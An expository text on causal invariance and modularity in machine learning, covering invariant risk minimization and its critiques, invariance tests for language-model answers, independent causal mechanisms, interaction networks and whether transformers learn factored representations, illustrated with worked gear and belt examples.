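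Suppose one wheel drives another of the same size through a belt that slips a little. Let X₁ be the speed of the driving wheel, Y the speed of the driven wheel and X₂ the reading of a slightly inaccurate speed sensor on the driven wheel, all measured as deviations from their averages. X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. The slip and the sensor's error each have a variance, or average squared deviation, of 1. X₁ has a variance of 1 on the first day and 4 on the second.

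An analyst who doesn't know what causes what tries to predict Y from each possible set of inputs. For each set, the analyst finds the weights that give the smallest average squared error on each day separately. A set passes if the weights and the distribution of the errors are the same on both days.

| Inputs | Weights on day 1 | Weights on day 2 | Error variance, days 1 and 2 | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
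| none | – | – | 2 and 5 | no |
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 | yes |
| X₂ | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.67 and 0.83 | no |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | yes |

The last set passes only because nothing has disturbed the sensor. The method therefore reports only the inputs that appear in every passing set, here X₁. If the variance of the sensor's error rose to 4 on a third day, the best weights for the pair would become 0.8 and 0.2, and the pair would fail too.

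The set of Y's direct causes should pass, because the way Y responds to them hasn't changed. With limited data a test might reject that set by accident, but the analyst can keep the probability of this below, say, 5 per cent. Whenever the true set passes, it contains every input that all the passing sets share, and the method selects only those shared inputs. So with a probability of at least 95 per cent, it selects no false causes. It may still miss real ones: if the two days were exactly alike, every set would pass, including the empty one, and the method would select nothing.

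The analyst doesn't need to know which variables the changes affected, but the changes must not affect Y directly. Peters and colleagues connect this requirement to Haavelmo's autonomy and to modularity, because it assumes that other mechanisms can change while the one producing Y stays the same. They illustrate the method with experiments in which biologists disabled individual genes. One gene's activity varied more in those experiments than in ordinary cells, but the difference was no longer significant once they accounted for a second gene's activity, so the second gene was a plausible cause of the first's activity.

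### Invariant risk minimization

Testing every set of inputs quickly becomes impractical, since 30 inputs form more than a billion sets. Photographs pose a further problem because their inputs are pixels, and no single pixel causes a picture to show a cow. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) wanted a method that could find both useful variables and invariant relations among them.

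"Invariant Risk Minimization" gives the example of a network that learns to distinguish cows from camels. Most of the cows in its training photographs stand on green pasture and most of the camels in deserts, so the network can do well by classifying the background. It then fails on a cow at the beach. Suppose the photographs come from two countries, and cows stand on grass in 80 per cent of the cow pictures from one country and 90 per cent from the other. The link between cows and grass is strong, but its strength varies. Developers usually shuffle all their examples together before training, which discards the information about how the link varies between countries.

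The method keeps the environments separate and splits the predictor into two parts. A representation φ turns the input into features, and a final step w turns the features into a prediction. With Rᵉ for the average error in environment e, training should

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ φ) over φ and w,

subject to w being the best possible final step for φ in every training environment.

If φ includes the colour of the background, the best w differs between the two countries, because grass is stronger evidence of a cow in one than in the other, but the same w can be best in both if φ includes only the animal's shape. The constraint favours features whose relation to the answer stays the same, even if the features are more common in one country because it has more cows.

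The first worked example in Arjovsky and colleagues has the same causal order as the belt and sensor, but the noise varies differently:

X₁ = noise with variance e²

Y = X₁ + noise with variance e²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

For the belt, this means that the driving speed and the slip become more variable together, while the sensor stays the same. Someone who wants to predict Y has two estimates of it. X₁ misses by the slip, with variance e², and X₂ misses by the sensor's error, with variance 1. The best combination weights each estimate in proportion to one divided by its variance, which gives

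weight on X₁ = 1/(e² + 1), weight on X₂ = e²/(e² + 1)

| | e² = 1 | e² = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Best weights on X₁ and X₂ together | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.8 |
| Average squared error with both | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Best weight on X₁ alone | 1 | 1 |
| Average squared error with X₁ alone | 1 | 4 |

Only the regression on X₁ has the same weight in both environments, and X₁ is also the cause of Y. But using X₁ alone gives larger errors in both. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all the data, so it will also use the sensor, X₂. With equal amounts of data from the two environments, the weights are about 0.29 on X₁ and 0.71 on X₂. The next table compares the average squared error of this pooled predictor with that of X₁ alone, including in two environments absent from the training data.

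| Environment | Pooled predictor | X₁ alone |
|---|---|---|
| e² = 1 (training) | 0.59 | 1 |
| e² = 4 (training) | 0.84 | 4 |
| e² = 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| e² = 1, sensor stuck at 1,000 | about 510,000 | 1 |

When the belt hardly slips, the pooled predictor still relies on a sensor that is now much less accurate than its other source. When the sensor sticks, the predictor's errors have no limit, because they grow with whatever number the sensor shows. Invariant causal prediction wouldn't help here, because the slip varies between the environments. The errors left after predicting from X₁ therefore have variances of 1 and 4, and the test rejects every set of inputs.

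The full objective is hard to compute, because checking the constraint means solving a separate minimisation problem for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty. They treat φ as the whole predictor, multiply its output by a number w fixed at 1, and measure how steeply the error in each environment would change if w moved slightly. Training then minimises

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(φ) + λ (slope of Rᵉ(w·φ) at w = 1)² ]

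where λ sets how much the penalty counts. For the pooled predictor, the slopes are about +0.61 at e² = 1 and −0.61 at e² = 4, so its predictions are too large in one environment and too small in the other. For X₁ alone, both slopes are zero. The pooled predictor has the lower total when λ is zero, but X₁ alone overtakes it once λ exceeds about 4.8.

In this example two environments are enough to single out the right answer. With weights a on X₁ and b on X₂, the slope is zero when

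e²(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b² = 0

If this holds for two different values of e², the bracket and b must both be zero. That leaves a² = a, so a is either 0 or 1. The predictor either ignores both inputs or uses X₁ with its correct weight, and the second option has the smaller error.

### Why the method disappointed

The same algebra shows why the penalty can fail with larger inputs. Each environment contributes one equation. The example has only two weights to determine, but a linear predictor for a colour photograph of 100 by 100 pixels has 30,000, one for each number in the image. Two environments would therefore leave an enormous range of solutions that satisfy the penalty. Training picks the one with the lowest error, which may well use the background.

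Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski found in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) that, for linear predictors, the method can keep unreliable features unless the environments outnumber them. For nonlinear predictors, it can fail badly when the test data differ enough from the training data, the situation it was supposed to handle. Kamath and colleagues found in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) that the full objective and the penalty that replaces it can give different results. Even on very simple problems, the penalised version can miss the intended invariance and do worse in new environments than ordinary training.

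In 2021, two of the method's inventors, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, compared it with many alternatives on image datasets. They found that ordinary training, if carefully tuned, did about as well as any of them. In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026) concedes that there was limited evidence that the method was better. He blames the difficulty of the optimisation and how little information labels contain. You can't tell from a label such as "cow" whether the person or network that produced it looked at the animal or at the grass.

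Researchers have tried several repairs. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) recasts the optimisation as a game in which each environment has its own classifier. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) addresses a limitation of the original method, whose main guarantee covers only linear representations and classifiers, and only when the training environments are diverse enough. Ahuja and colleagues added a penalty on how much information the representation keeps, and others developed Bayesian versions or treated accuracy and invariance as separate goals to balance. XRM (2024) looks for environments in data not already divided into them, and *Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025) extends the approach to data without labels.

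### Invariance as a test of a model's answers

Lopez-Paz now proposes to use invariance when a language model answers a question, instead of building it into training. He starts from the claim that being probable is neither necessary nor sufficient for being true. Improbable things happen, such as a particular person winning the lottery. If the sentence "The capital of France is Berlin" appeared often enough in the training data, a model that had learned the data well would repeat it.

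The lottery example is weaker than the Berlin example. A low probability that a ticket will win is correct even if the ticket then wins, and a model that has just processed a report of the win can assign a high probability to the winner's name. The Berlin example does show that training on text can make a falsehood probable.

The next premise is that a good fit to the training data doesn't determine which rule a model has learned, as the copying and parity rules showed. In Lopez-Paz's example, a network that correctly adds any two three-digit binary numbers may have learned to carry digits or stored the answers to all 64 possible sums. The example with X₁ and X₂ supports the stronger point that the causal rule can fit the training data worse than a rule that exploits a spurious correlation.

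Lopez-Paz then takes from Nozick the idea that objective facts stay the same under admissible transformations. People accept that Paris is the capital of France because encyclopedias, newspapers, teachers and friends all agree on it. McGinn's objection matters less here if we treat such agreement as evidence of truth rather than as what makes something true. The last premise is that a language model's equivalent of an environment is the context of a question, such as the language it is asked in or a profession the model is told to adopt. Lopez-Paz concludes that we should judge an answer by whether it stays the same across contexts rather than by its probability in any one of them.

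He sketches a procedure for doing this:

1. Take a question and ask the model which perspectives or irrelevant factors could change its answer.
2. Have the model answer the question from each of those perspectives, writing out its reasoning.
3. Give it all the answers and ask what is invariant across them.
4. If desired, train the model further on the question and the shared answer.

The perspectives on a patient's symptoms might be those of a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist. Self-consistency, an existing technique, puts the same question to a model repeatedly and takes the most common answer. Lopez-Paz's procedure changes the context each time and keeps only what the answers share, even if no single context made that shared part likely. If they share nothing, the model should decline to answer. With too many contexts, the answers may share only something too vague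 to be useful.

Lopez-Paz expects this to work better than invariant risk minimization because a language model can write out its reasoning. An image classifier outputs only "waterbird", while a language model might write that it doesn't recognise the bird but can see water behind it, which reveals the shortcut. He acknowledges that this helps only if the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. He reports no experiments with the procedure. He also responds to the objection that enough data would make principles of invariance unnecessary, arguing that the world keeps producing new environments.

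One difficulty is that nobody tells the model or its users which changes are admissible. In the belt example, if both environments had e² = 1, the weights 0.5 and 0.5 would look invariant. If we also allowed changes in how firmly the belt grips, even the weight on X₁ would vary. Lopez-Paz quotes the philosopher Federica Russo, who found "no 'golden recipe'" for choosing environments in social science. Nozick thought that scientists discover facts and admissible transformations together, using each to correct the other. Lopez-Paz hopes that a model could do something similar by proposing its own contexts, but he accepts that the result can only be as good as those contexts. If a model that keeps learning after its release treated successive months as environments, it would reject anything that had only recently become true, so he suggests using unrelated groups of users instead.

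The other difficulty is that contexts produced by one model share its errors. Suppose each of ten answers has a 20 per cent chance of containing a certain mistake. If the mistakes occur independently, all ten answers contain it about once in ten million cases. If the mistake comes from the training data and affects every context alike, all ten contain it in 20 per cent of cases, so ten answers that agree are no more reliable than one. Lopez-Paz recommends drawing on other models, retrieved documents or experiments to catch such errors.

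A model's answer can stay the same across contexts and still be wrong. Suppose a model has learned only the parity rule and is asked about the locked ring of three gears. Its answer will be that the last gear turns the same way as the first, whether the prompt casts it as a mechanic, a geometry teacher or a toy designer, but no gear in the ring can turn. In Woodward's terms, a new persona changes only the background conditions, like moving Mars while the coins stay in the pocket. Changing the gears in the question, by opening the ring or adding a fourth gear, would be closer to an intervention. The correct answer would then change, and the test would be whether a single rule in the model's reasoning gets every case right. Even that wouldn't expose a false claim about gears that runs through all of the model's training data, but meshing three real gears and trying to turn one would.

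## Modularity: mechanisms that can change one at a time

A description of a system is modular if one mechanism can change without disturbing the others. Modularity is therefore a property of the whole description, unlike invariance, which is a property of a single relation. In 1999 the philosophers Daniel Hausman and James Woodward defined modularity precisely for systems of equations in which each equation gives one variable in terms of its direct causes. Such a system is modular if an intervention that sets one variable overrides only that variable's equation and leaves the others true. They required this only for some range of values, since an extreme enough intervention can disrupt any system.

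For three gears in a row, with a motor on the first, the equations are

ω₂ = −(r₁/r₂) ω₁

ω₃ = −(r₂/r₃) ω₂

To test them, someone has to set ω₂ from outside. This means separating the first and middle gears, say by sliding the first along its axle until their teeth no longer meet, and then turning the middle gear by hand. If the teeth still met, grabbing the middle gear would hold back the first gear too, because the contact rule has no direction. The first gear counts as the cause only because the motor drives it. Once the gears are separated and the middle one is turned by hand, the first equation fails, but the second still holds because the third gear follows the middle one in the same ratio as before.

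### Swapping one gear

In the earlier example, the gears had 20, 40 and 10 teeth. If a mechanic replaces the 40-tooth gear with a 15-tooth one, the ratio in the first equation changes from −1/2 to −4/3, and the ratio in the second from −4 to −1.5. Changing this one part changes both equations because the size of the middle gear appears in both.

A different choice of variables removes the problem. Let N be a gear's tooth count and v the number of teeth it carries past a contact each minute, positive for clockwise. The same train is then

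v₁ = N₁ω₁

v₂ = −v₁ and ω₂ = v₂/N₂

v₃ = −v₂ and ω₃ = v₃/N₃

At 60 rpm, the three values of v are 1,200, −1,200 and 1,200 before and after the swap. The swap changes only the equation ω₂ = v₂/N₂, which takes the middle gear from −30 to −80 rpm. Whether the machine looks modular therefore depends on how we describe it.

Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science, argued in the early 2000s that many real systems are not modular. Her best-known example is a carburettor, the part of an older petrol engine that mixes fuel with air. Several causal relations inside it depend on the shape of one chamber, so redesigning the chamber to change one relation also changes the others. Sharing a part in this way is often good engineering, because a separate part for every relation would waste space and material. Gears on fixed axles are not modular either. The distance between two axles has to equal the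 sum of the two gears' radii, so a smaller middle gear on the old axle would lose contact with both neighbours. The swap above works only if the mechanic also moves the axles.

One reply is that reshaping the chamber is the wrong kind of change, because modularity concerns what happens when someone sets a single variable. A person could do that by injecting fuel at one point and leaving the chamber alone. Hausman and Woodward favour another reply, that mechanisms count as distinct only if it is possible to interfere with them separately. If two equations can't be changed separately, they describe one mechanism, and a better description would make that clear.

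The first reply works wherever such an override is possible. But the second lets a defender blame any failure of modularity on the description, which comes close to making modularity true by definition. A better description was easy to find for gears, but whether one exists for an economy or a living cell is a factual question, and Cartwright's examples are a good reason not to assume the answer.

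### Independent mechanisms and sparse shifts

Machine-learning researchers have turned modularity into a claim about probabilities. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, call it the principle of independent causal mechanisms. It holds that the process generating a system's variables consists of "autonomous modules that do not inform or influence each other". They write the joint probability of all the variables as a product with one factor per mechanism:

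P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | causes of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | causes of Xₙ)

The vertical bar means "given". Their example uses the altitude and average temperature of weather stations. The distribution of station altitudes differs between Austria and Switzerland, but the temperature at a given altitude should be about the same in both. The probability of an altitude given a temperature is not stable in this way.

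Schölkopf and colleagues derive the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis from this principle. The hypothesis is that a small change in conditions should usually change only a few of the causal factors. If we factor the same probabilities in a way that doesn't follow the causes, many or all of the factors may change at once.

Pairs of gears give a numerical example. In one workshop, the first gear always has 20 teeth, and a motor turns it at 60 or 120 rpm, equally often. The second gear has 20 or 40 teeth, also equally often, so it turns at 30, 60 or 120 rpm. An analyst records only the two speeds, ignoring direction. Another workshop uses the faster motor speed 80 per cent of the time. A third keeps the original mix of motor speeds, but 80 per cent of its second gears have 40 teeth.

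| | Original workshop | More fast motors | More large gears |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Following the causes** | | | |
| P(motor at 60) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| P(second gear at 60, given motor at 60) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| **Against the causes** | | | |
| P(second gear at 30, 60, 120) | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 |
| P(motor at 60, given second gear at 60) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Each new workshop differs from the original in one causal factor but in both of the reversed factors. A learner who had stored the causal factors would therefore need to relearn only one of them. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) attributes this advantage to modular models. Counting the changed factors can also reveal which variable is the cause. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022)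 scores each candidate causal structure by how many of its factors change between environments. Over the three possible pairs of workshops, the structure in which the motor drives the gear has four changes and the reverse has five, so the correct structure is chosen because it has fewer changes. The margin is narrow because the two new workshops differ from each other in both causal factors but in only one of the reversed factors.

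The method could fail if several mechanisms changed together in just the right way. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) gives a reason to think this is rare. In its example of a child and a light barrier that takes a measurement, an experimenter can replace the child or move the barrier. To change the distribution of the effect while keeping the distribution of the cause given the effect fixed, the experimenter would have to do both and match the two changes in a contrived way.

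Variables can be strongly correlated even when the mechanisms connecting them are independent. The speeds of meshing gears are almost perfectly correlated, but a mechanic can remove one contact and leave the next intact. The principle also requires that knowing one mechanism give no information about another, and gears satisfy this requirement less well. Schölkopf and colleagues express it in terms of compression. If two mechanisms are independent, compressing their descriptions together saves no space over compressing them separately. But every contact in a gear train follows the same rule, so a description of one contact greatly shortens the description of the next. A gear train passes this test only if we treat the contact rule as already known and compare what is left, such as the sizes of the gears. Because the rule repeats, a learner also benefits from storing it once and reusing it.

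### Constant relations without separate parts

A relation can be highly invariant without being a mechanism that anyone can change on its own. A car's differential is a set of gears that lets the two driven wheels turn at different speeds in a bend. The two speeds always add up to twice the speed of the housing that the engine turns. If the housing turns at 100 rpm, the wheels might both turn at 100, or one might spin at 200 on ice while the other stands still. The total stays at 200 through any change in grip, load or steering. We could write it as two equations, one for each wheel:

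left = 200 − right

right = 200 − left

These two equations express the same fact. Any damage to the differential that makes one equation fail makes the other fail too, so the pair is not modular. Conserved totals in physics are similar. The total momentum of two colliding balls is the same before and after the collision, whatever the balls are made of, but neither ball contains a removable part that keeps the total constant.

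A system can also be modular without its mechanisms being invariant. Suppose two rubber belts link three wheels in a row, and each belt slips by 2 per cent on dry days and 10 per cent on damp ones. Each belt's speed ratio changes with the weather, so neither ratio is invariant. But if someone replaces the first belt with a chain, the second still slips by the same amounts, so the system is modular. Methods that search for stable relations, such as invariant risk minimization, would reject both belts' speed ratios, even though each belt is a separate mechanism.

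### Building the parts into a network

If modular models are easier to adapt, engineers can try to build the modules in. *Interaction Networks for Learning about Objects, Relations and Physics* (Battaglia, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) splits the task of predicting how objects move between two small networks. The relation network takes a pair of objects and computes the effect of one on the other. The object network takes one object and the sum of the effects on it, and predicts how that object will move next. The model reuses the same relation network for every pair and the same object network for every object.

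Consider three equal gears in a row whose teeth have just engaged. A motor holds the first at 60 rpm and the other two are still at rest. A real interaction network would learn both functions from data, but simple hand-written ones are enough to show a single prediction step:

1. List the objects with their states. Here these are the speeds 60, 0 and 0.
2. List the relations. Each contact counts once in each direction, so there are four: gear 1 on 2, 2 on 1, 2 on 3 and 3 on 2.
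3. Apply the relation function to each pair. Let the effect on the receiving gear be minus the sum of the two speeds, which is zero when the gears turn at equal and opposite speeds.
4. Add up the effects on each gear.
5. Apply the object function. Let the new speed be the old speed plus half the summed effect, except that the motor, which enters as an external input, keeps the first gear at 60.

| | Gear 1 | Gear 2 | Gear 3 |
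|---|---|---|---|
| Speed before | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of left neighbour | – | −60 | 0 |
| Effect of right neighbour | −60 | 0 | – |
| Sum of effects | −60 | −60 | 0 |
| Speed after | 60 (motor) | −30 | 0 |

The program feeds the new speeds back in to simulate the next step, which gives −30 and 15 for the second and third gears. Over further steps, the speeds gradually approach the correct −60 and 60. Adding a fourth gear requires one more object and two more relations, but no change to either function. This is the separation between reusable rules and bindings that Posner and colleagues ask for. But the user supplies the list of relations, so the network doesn't discover the bindings.

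Battaglia and colleagues tested their networks on simulated bodies attracting one another by gravity, balls bouncing in a box, and strings of masses and springs falling onto a solid disc. They trained the networks on a million single steps from each kind of scene. They compared them with a rule that objects keep their current velocity, an ordinary network that received all the data as one long list, and an interaction network without its relation part. The table gives the average squared error in predicted velocity.

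| | Gravity | Balls | String |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 82 | 0.074 | 0.018 |
| Ordinary network | 79 | 0.072 | 0.016 |
| Without relations | 76 | 0.074 | 0.017 |
| Interaction network | 0.25 | 0.0020 | 0.0011 |

The ordinary network could in principle have learned the interactions, but it would have had to learn them separately for each pair. Sharing one relation function also helped with numbers of objects not seen in training. A network trained on six gravitating bodies had an error of 0.052 on three bodies, lower than the 0.21 of a network trained on three. Its error on twelve bodies was 7.8, somewhat higher than the 5.2 of a network trained on twelve. In the ball task, the error on nine balls was about twice that of a network trained on nine, but still far below that of the constant-velocity rule.

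Good transfer of this kind is evidence that the relation function captures something reusable. It doesn't show that the function contains the law of gravitation, although researchers later recovered that law from a related network trained on planetary orbits.

### Why rigid contact is hard

Gravity changes smoothly with distance, while contact between rigid objects is abrupt. Two balls that are almost touching don't affect each other, but when they collide, both velocities change suddenly. A small error in predicted position can therefore change whether a model predicts a collision. Neural networks usually compute continuous functions, so they have to approximate this sudden jump with a very steep slope.

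Collisions are also rare. In the data of Battaglia and colleagues, each ball collided on fewer than 1 per cent of the steps and moved in a straight line on the rest. The constant-velocity rule is exactly right on those other steps, so its average error of 0.074 comes entirely from collisions. A learner can therefore predict more than 99 per cent of the steps correctly without having learned anything about contact.

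Gears add a difficulty that bouncing balls mostly lack, because their contacts last and form chains. In the worked example, an effect crosses only one contact per step, so the third gear didn't move in the first step. Both driven gears took 21 steps to come within 1 rpm of their correct speeds, whereas real rigid gears that are already in mesh start together. The error is worse if the third gear also touches the first, forming a ring. Rigid gears would then lock, but with the same two functions, the soft contact rule predicts that the speeds settle at 60, −20 and −20, with every contact slipping by the same amount.

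Later simulators addressed these problems. The graph network simulator that Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues published in 2020 passes effects between neighbours ten times before each prediction, so a change at the start of a chain can reach the eleventh object in one step. ContactNets, published the same year by Pfrommer, Halm and Posa, uses a network to learn smooth quantities, such as the distance between two surfaces, and a separate calculation to derive the sudden forces of contact from them. A minute of data on real tossed cubes was enough to train the network.

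Allen and colleagues found in 2022 that a general graph network could learn abrupt contact without a special component for it, contrary to what that design suggested. After training on only 8 to 16 throws, the network predicted the motion of the tossed cubes more accurately than carefully engineered robotics simulators did. FIGNet, a 2023 version, computes interactions between the faces of objects instead of points on them, which makes it better at complicated shapes. Abruptness is therefore a practical obstacle that researchers have largely learned to handle in learned simulators. All of these systems still start from a list of objects and a fixed method for deciding which pairs might interact.

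### Learning which mechanism applies

An interaction network uses a single relation function for all interactions, sometimes with the type of relation as an input. *Compete and Compose* (Lei, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) introduces COMET, a system designed to discover several kinds of interaction by itself and reuse them in new settings. COMET contains several small networks called mechanisms, each of which uses the states of two objects to predict how one of them will change.

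Training has two phases. In the competition phase, every mechanism makes a prediction for every object, using each possible partner in turn. The program compares all these predictions with what happened and updates only the mechanism that came closest. With zᵢ for the current state of object i, zᵢ′ for its next state, and Δzᵢ(m, j) for the change that mechanism m predicts with object j as partner, training minimises

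Σᵢ min over m and j of distance(zᵢ + Δzᵢ(m, j), zᵢ′)

For example, a mechanism that is slightly better at predicting repulsion is selected for more cases of repulsion and improves further. In the composition phase, COMET keeps the mechanisms fixed in a new environment and trains a classifier to choose the mechanism and interaction partner for each object.

Competition can also fail if one mechanism starts out slightly better at everything and wins all the data. To prevent this, Lei and colleagues first train all the mechanisms equally. They also make each winner predict several steps in a row, which prevents rapid switching between mechanisms.

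COMET was tested on coloured particles, simulated traffic and a simple hockey game. The particles could move in straight lines, attract, repel, act as if joined by springs, or spiral towards the centre, and each environment assigned these behaviours by different rules. In all three domains, the mechanisms that COMET selected through competition matched the true types of interaction fairly well, although it was trained without labels for those types. Neural Production Systems, a similar system that learned its mechanisms and how to choose between them at the same time, showed no such match.

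COMET also reused a mechanism in traffic. It had trained on environments where all the cars drove at normal speed or all drove slowly. In the new environment, only the orange car was slow, so the blue car had to brake behind it. COMET applied the same slow-driving mechanism to both cars. With few examples from the new environment, it made smaller errors than the two comparison systems on particles and traffic. With plenty of data, all three did about equally well.

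In hockey, a graph network without separate mechanisms predicted better than COMET. Lei and colleagues suggest this is because each COMET mechanism takes only one partner into account, while hockey players respond to everything on the rink. One mechanism also represented different behaviours in different players, moving towards the net for attackers and intercepting shots for defenders. COMET would probably have the same problem of considering only one partner with a ring of three gears, which locks because each gear's two neighbours push it in opposite directions. COMET also can't add a mechanism in the composition phase, so it can recombine the mechanisms it has learned but can't adapt to a kind of interaction that none of them covers.

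### Whether ordinary training separates the parts

Language models have no component set aside for each mechanism, so any separation has to come from training. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) suspect that training often produces a "fractured entangled representation" instead. A representation is fractured if a network stores one concept as several disconnected pieces, each for a different context. It is entangled if behaviours that should be independent affect each other. A fractured network might have one circuit for contact between small gears and another for contact between large ones. If it were also entangled, adjusting either circuit might change how the network handled the gears' colours. The ideal is a "unified factored representation", which stores each concept once and keeps unrelated concepts apart.

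Kumar and colleagues' main experiment compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the position of a pixel and outputs its colour, so one image shows its response to every possible input. An image can also show the activity of any single neuron across all positions. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose the pictures they liked from sets of 15 and the program made altered copies of the networks that drew them. The researchers converted this network to a standard layered form. They then gave a second network the same layout but random weights, the adjustable numbers that set the strength of each connection, and trained it in the usual way to reproduce the skull.

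The two pictures look identical, but the networks that produce them are very different inside. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and particular neurons correspond to the mouth or the eyes. The conventionally trained network has no symmetrical picture in any of its 12 inner layers, only in the output. Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made an eye wink. In the other network, changing single weights distorted the skull without producing any meaningful variation. Two further Picbreeder images gave similar results.

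The skull networks show that a network can produce perfect outputs without having modular internals. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general problem that two representations can be equivalent on observed data but give different results under intervention. The skull networks are an extreme case because they produce the same output for every input, and only changing their weights reveals the difference. However, changing the weights is an intervention on the network rather than on a skull.

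The comparison also favours Picbreeder because its program altered networks and let people choose among the results, so a network whose alterations produced sensible pictures was more likely to have interesting descendants. Ordinary training never rewards that property. The second network also had only one picture to learn, so there were no other skulls or faces for which storing symmetry once would have helped. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that more data might lead a network to store symmetry once, but they doubt this would help at the frontiers of knowledge, where data are scarce. They also think the order of learning matters, since symmetry appeared early among the skull's ancestors and later features built on it.

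Their evidence from large models is weaker. In three attempts at each problem, GPT-3 (2020) always added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers correctly but always answered 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace the numbers at chosen positions in a list but failed to do the same with the words of a sentence, again in three attempts each. Such failures could come from separate circuits for the two contexts, a single circuit that receives poorer input in one of them, or a competing tendency to keep sentences grammatical. Telling these explanations apart would require examining the models' internal activity.

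### Evidence for factored representations

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences produced by five hidden processes running side by side. At each step, three of the processes each emitted one of three symbols and the other two each emitted one of four, giving 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 possible combinations. The transformer received each combination as a single token, with nothing to indicate that there were five processes.

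To predict each process, the network has to keep track of its hidden state. This takes two numbers per process. For a process with three possible hidden states, these could be the probabilities of two of them, since the third follows. If the processes are independent, the network can track each one separately, which takes 5 × 2 = 10 numbers. Alternatively, it could keep a probability for every combination of hidden states. In general, for processes with d₁, …, dₙ hidden dimensions, the two options need

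factored: (d₁ − 1) + … + (dₙ − 1)

joint: d₁ × … × dₙ − 1

With five processes of three dimensions each, the joint option needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 numbers. Both options allow perfect predictions here, so the task itself doesn't favour either.

Shai and colleagues measured how many independent directions account for 95 per cent of the variation in internal activity. The number was about 100 before training and 11 afterwards. The factored option would give 10 by this measure, and the joint option 135. The activity for different processes also lay in nearly perpendicular directions, so a change in one hardly affected the others. Larger transformers also used the factored option, although they had ample room for the joint one. When each process depended on the outputs of those before it, the number was again about 10. Some older types of network showed the same tendency more weakly.

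In a harder test, a random token sometimes replaced the true one. The factored option then loses information. If the reading for one gearbox looks very unlikely, the whole code number was probably random, so the observer should also trust the other four readings less. Five separate sets of probabilities can't record such connections. For example, if two levers are each up with probability one half, their separate probabilities are the same whether the levers move independently or always together. Even when half of the tokens were random, the transformers settled on about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and only later used more to improve their predictions. Shai and colleagues interpret this as an inductive bias towards factoring.

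These results count against the idea that ordinary training generally produces entangled representations, but they are weaker evidence about fracture. Three of the five processes in the main experiment followed the same rule, so a network could have stored that rule once and applied it three times, or stored three copies. The experiment didn't distinguish these possibilities, because separate directions for the three states are compatible with both. The processes were also truly separate, whereas a skull's left and right halves are two instances of one pattern.

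To study whether networks share a rule across contexts, researchers have also trained them on several sets of game rules. *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, September 2026) examined the question in 45 tiny transformers with 4,051 adjustable numbers each. The data came from three contexts, each with its own vocabulary of six tokens. In every context, a cause with two possible values influenced two effects, and each effect matched the cause with a probability of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the context. The three tokens for the cause and its effects appeared in random order.

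A gear version would have a motor that is equally likely to turn either way and two dirty windows, each of which independently shows the motor's direction correctly 80 per cent of the time. If one window shows "clockwise", the odds are 4 to 1 that the motor turns clockwise. If both do, the odds are 16 to 1, a probability of about 94 per cent. If they disagree, the odds are even. The evidence adds up on a logarithmic scale. If p is the probability that a window is correct and λ = ln(p/(1 − p)), one window contributes λ, two that agree contribute 2λ, and two that disagree cancel.

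In one of three contexts, Mohammadpour and Franke never trained the networks to predict the cause when it came after both effects. The networks could still learn what each token meant in that context, but they had to learn from the other two contexts how to combine two pieces of evidence. They did this fairly well. Their errors on the withheld cases were about ten times their overall errors, but far below those of a random baseline.

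Inside the networks, one direction of activity represented which value of the cause the evidence favoured, and it worked the same way in all three contexts. It did not represent the amount of evidence, since two effects that agreed gave the same reading as one. A later rescaling step accounted for the amount by amplifying the signal when the network had received two effects. In the withheld cases, the change that drives this amplification was only 67 per cent of its usual size, so the networks were less confident than they should have been. Mohammadpour and Franke traced the shortfall to many small misalignments between components.

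They also pushed the activity along the shared direction. The predicted probabilities of the cause and the remaining effect shifted together, closely following the rules of probability, so the network uses the direction.

The networks share a way of inferring a cause from its effects, which is different from a model of how the cause produces them. A chain in which one effect influences the cause, which then influences the other effect, can generate exactly the same sequences, so the network could not have learned from the data which arrangement was real. The intervention changed the network's estimate of what was likely in the current case, but not how it combined evidence. A test of modularity would change how the network combines evidence in one context and check whether it still works in the other two. If all three contexts rely on one shared rule, they should change together, just as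 a new contact rule would affect every pair of gears.

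## Does learning to predict text force a model to learn mechanisms?

Mohammadpour and Franke trained their small networks only to predict the next token, yet the networks learned a way of combining evidence that also worked on withheld cases. Some researchers think that language models learn far more in the same way, because they could not predict text well otherwise. In March 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" that produced the token.

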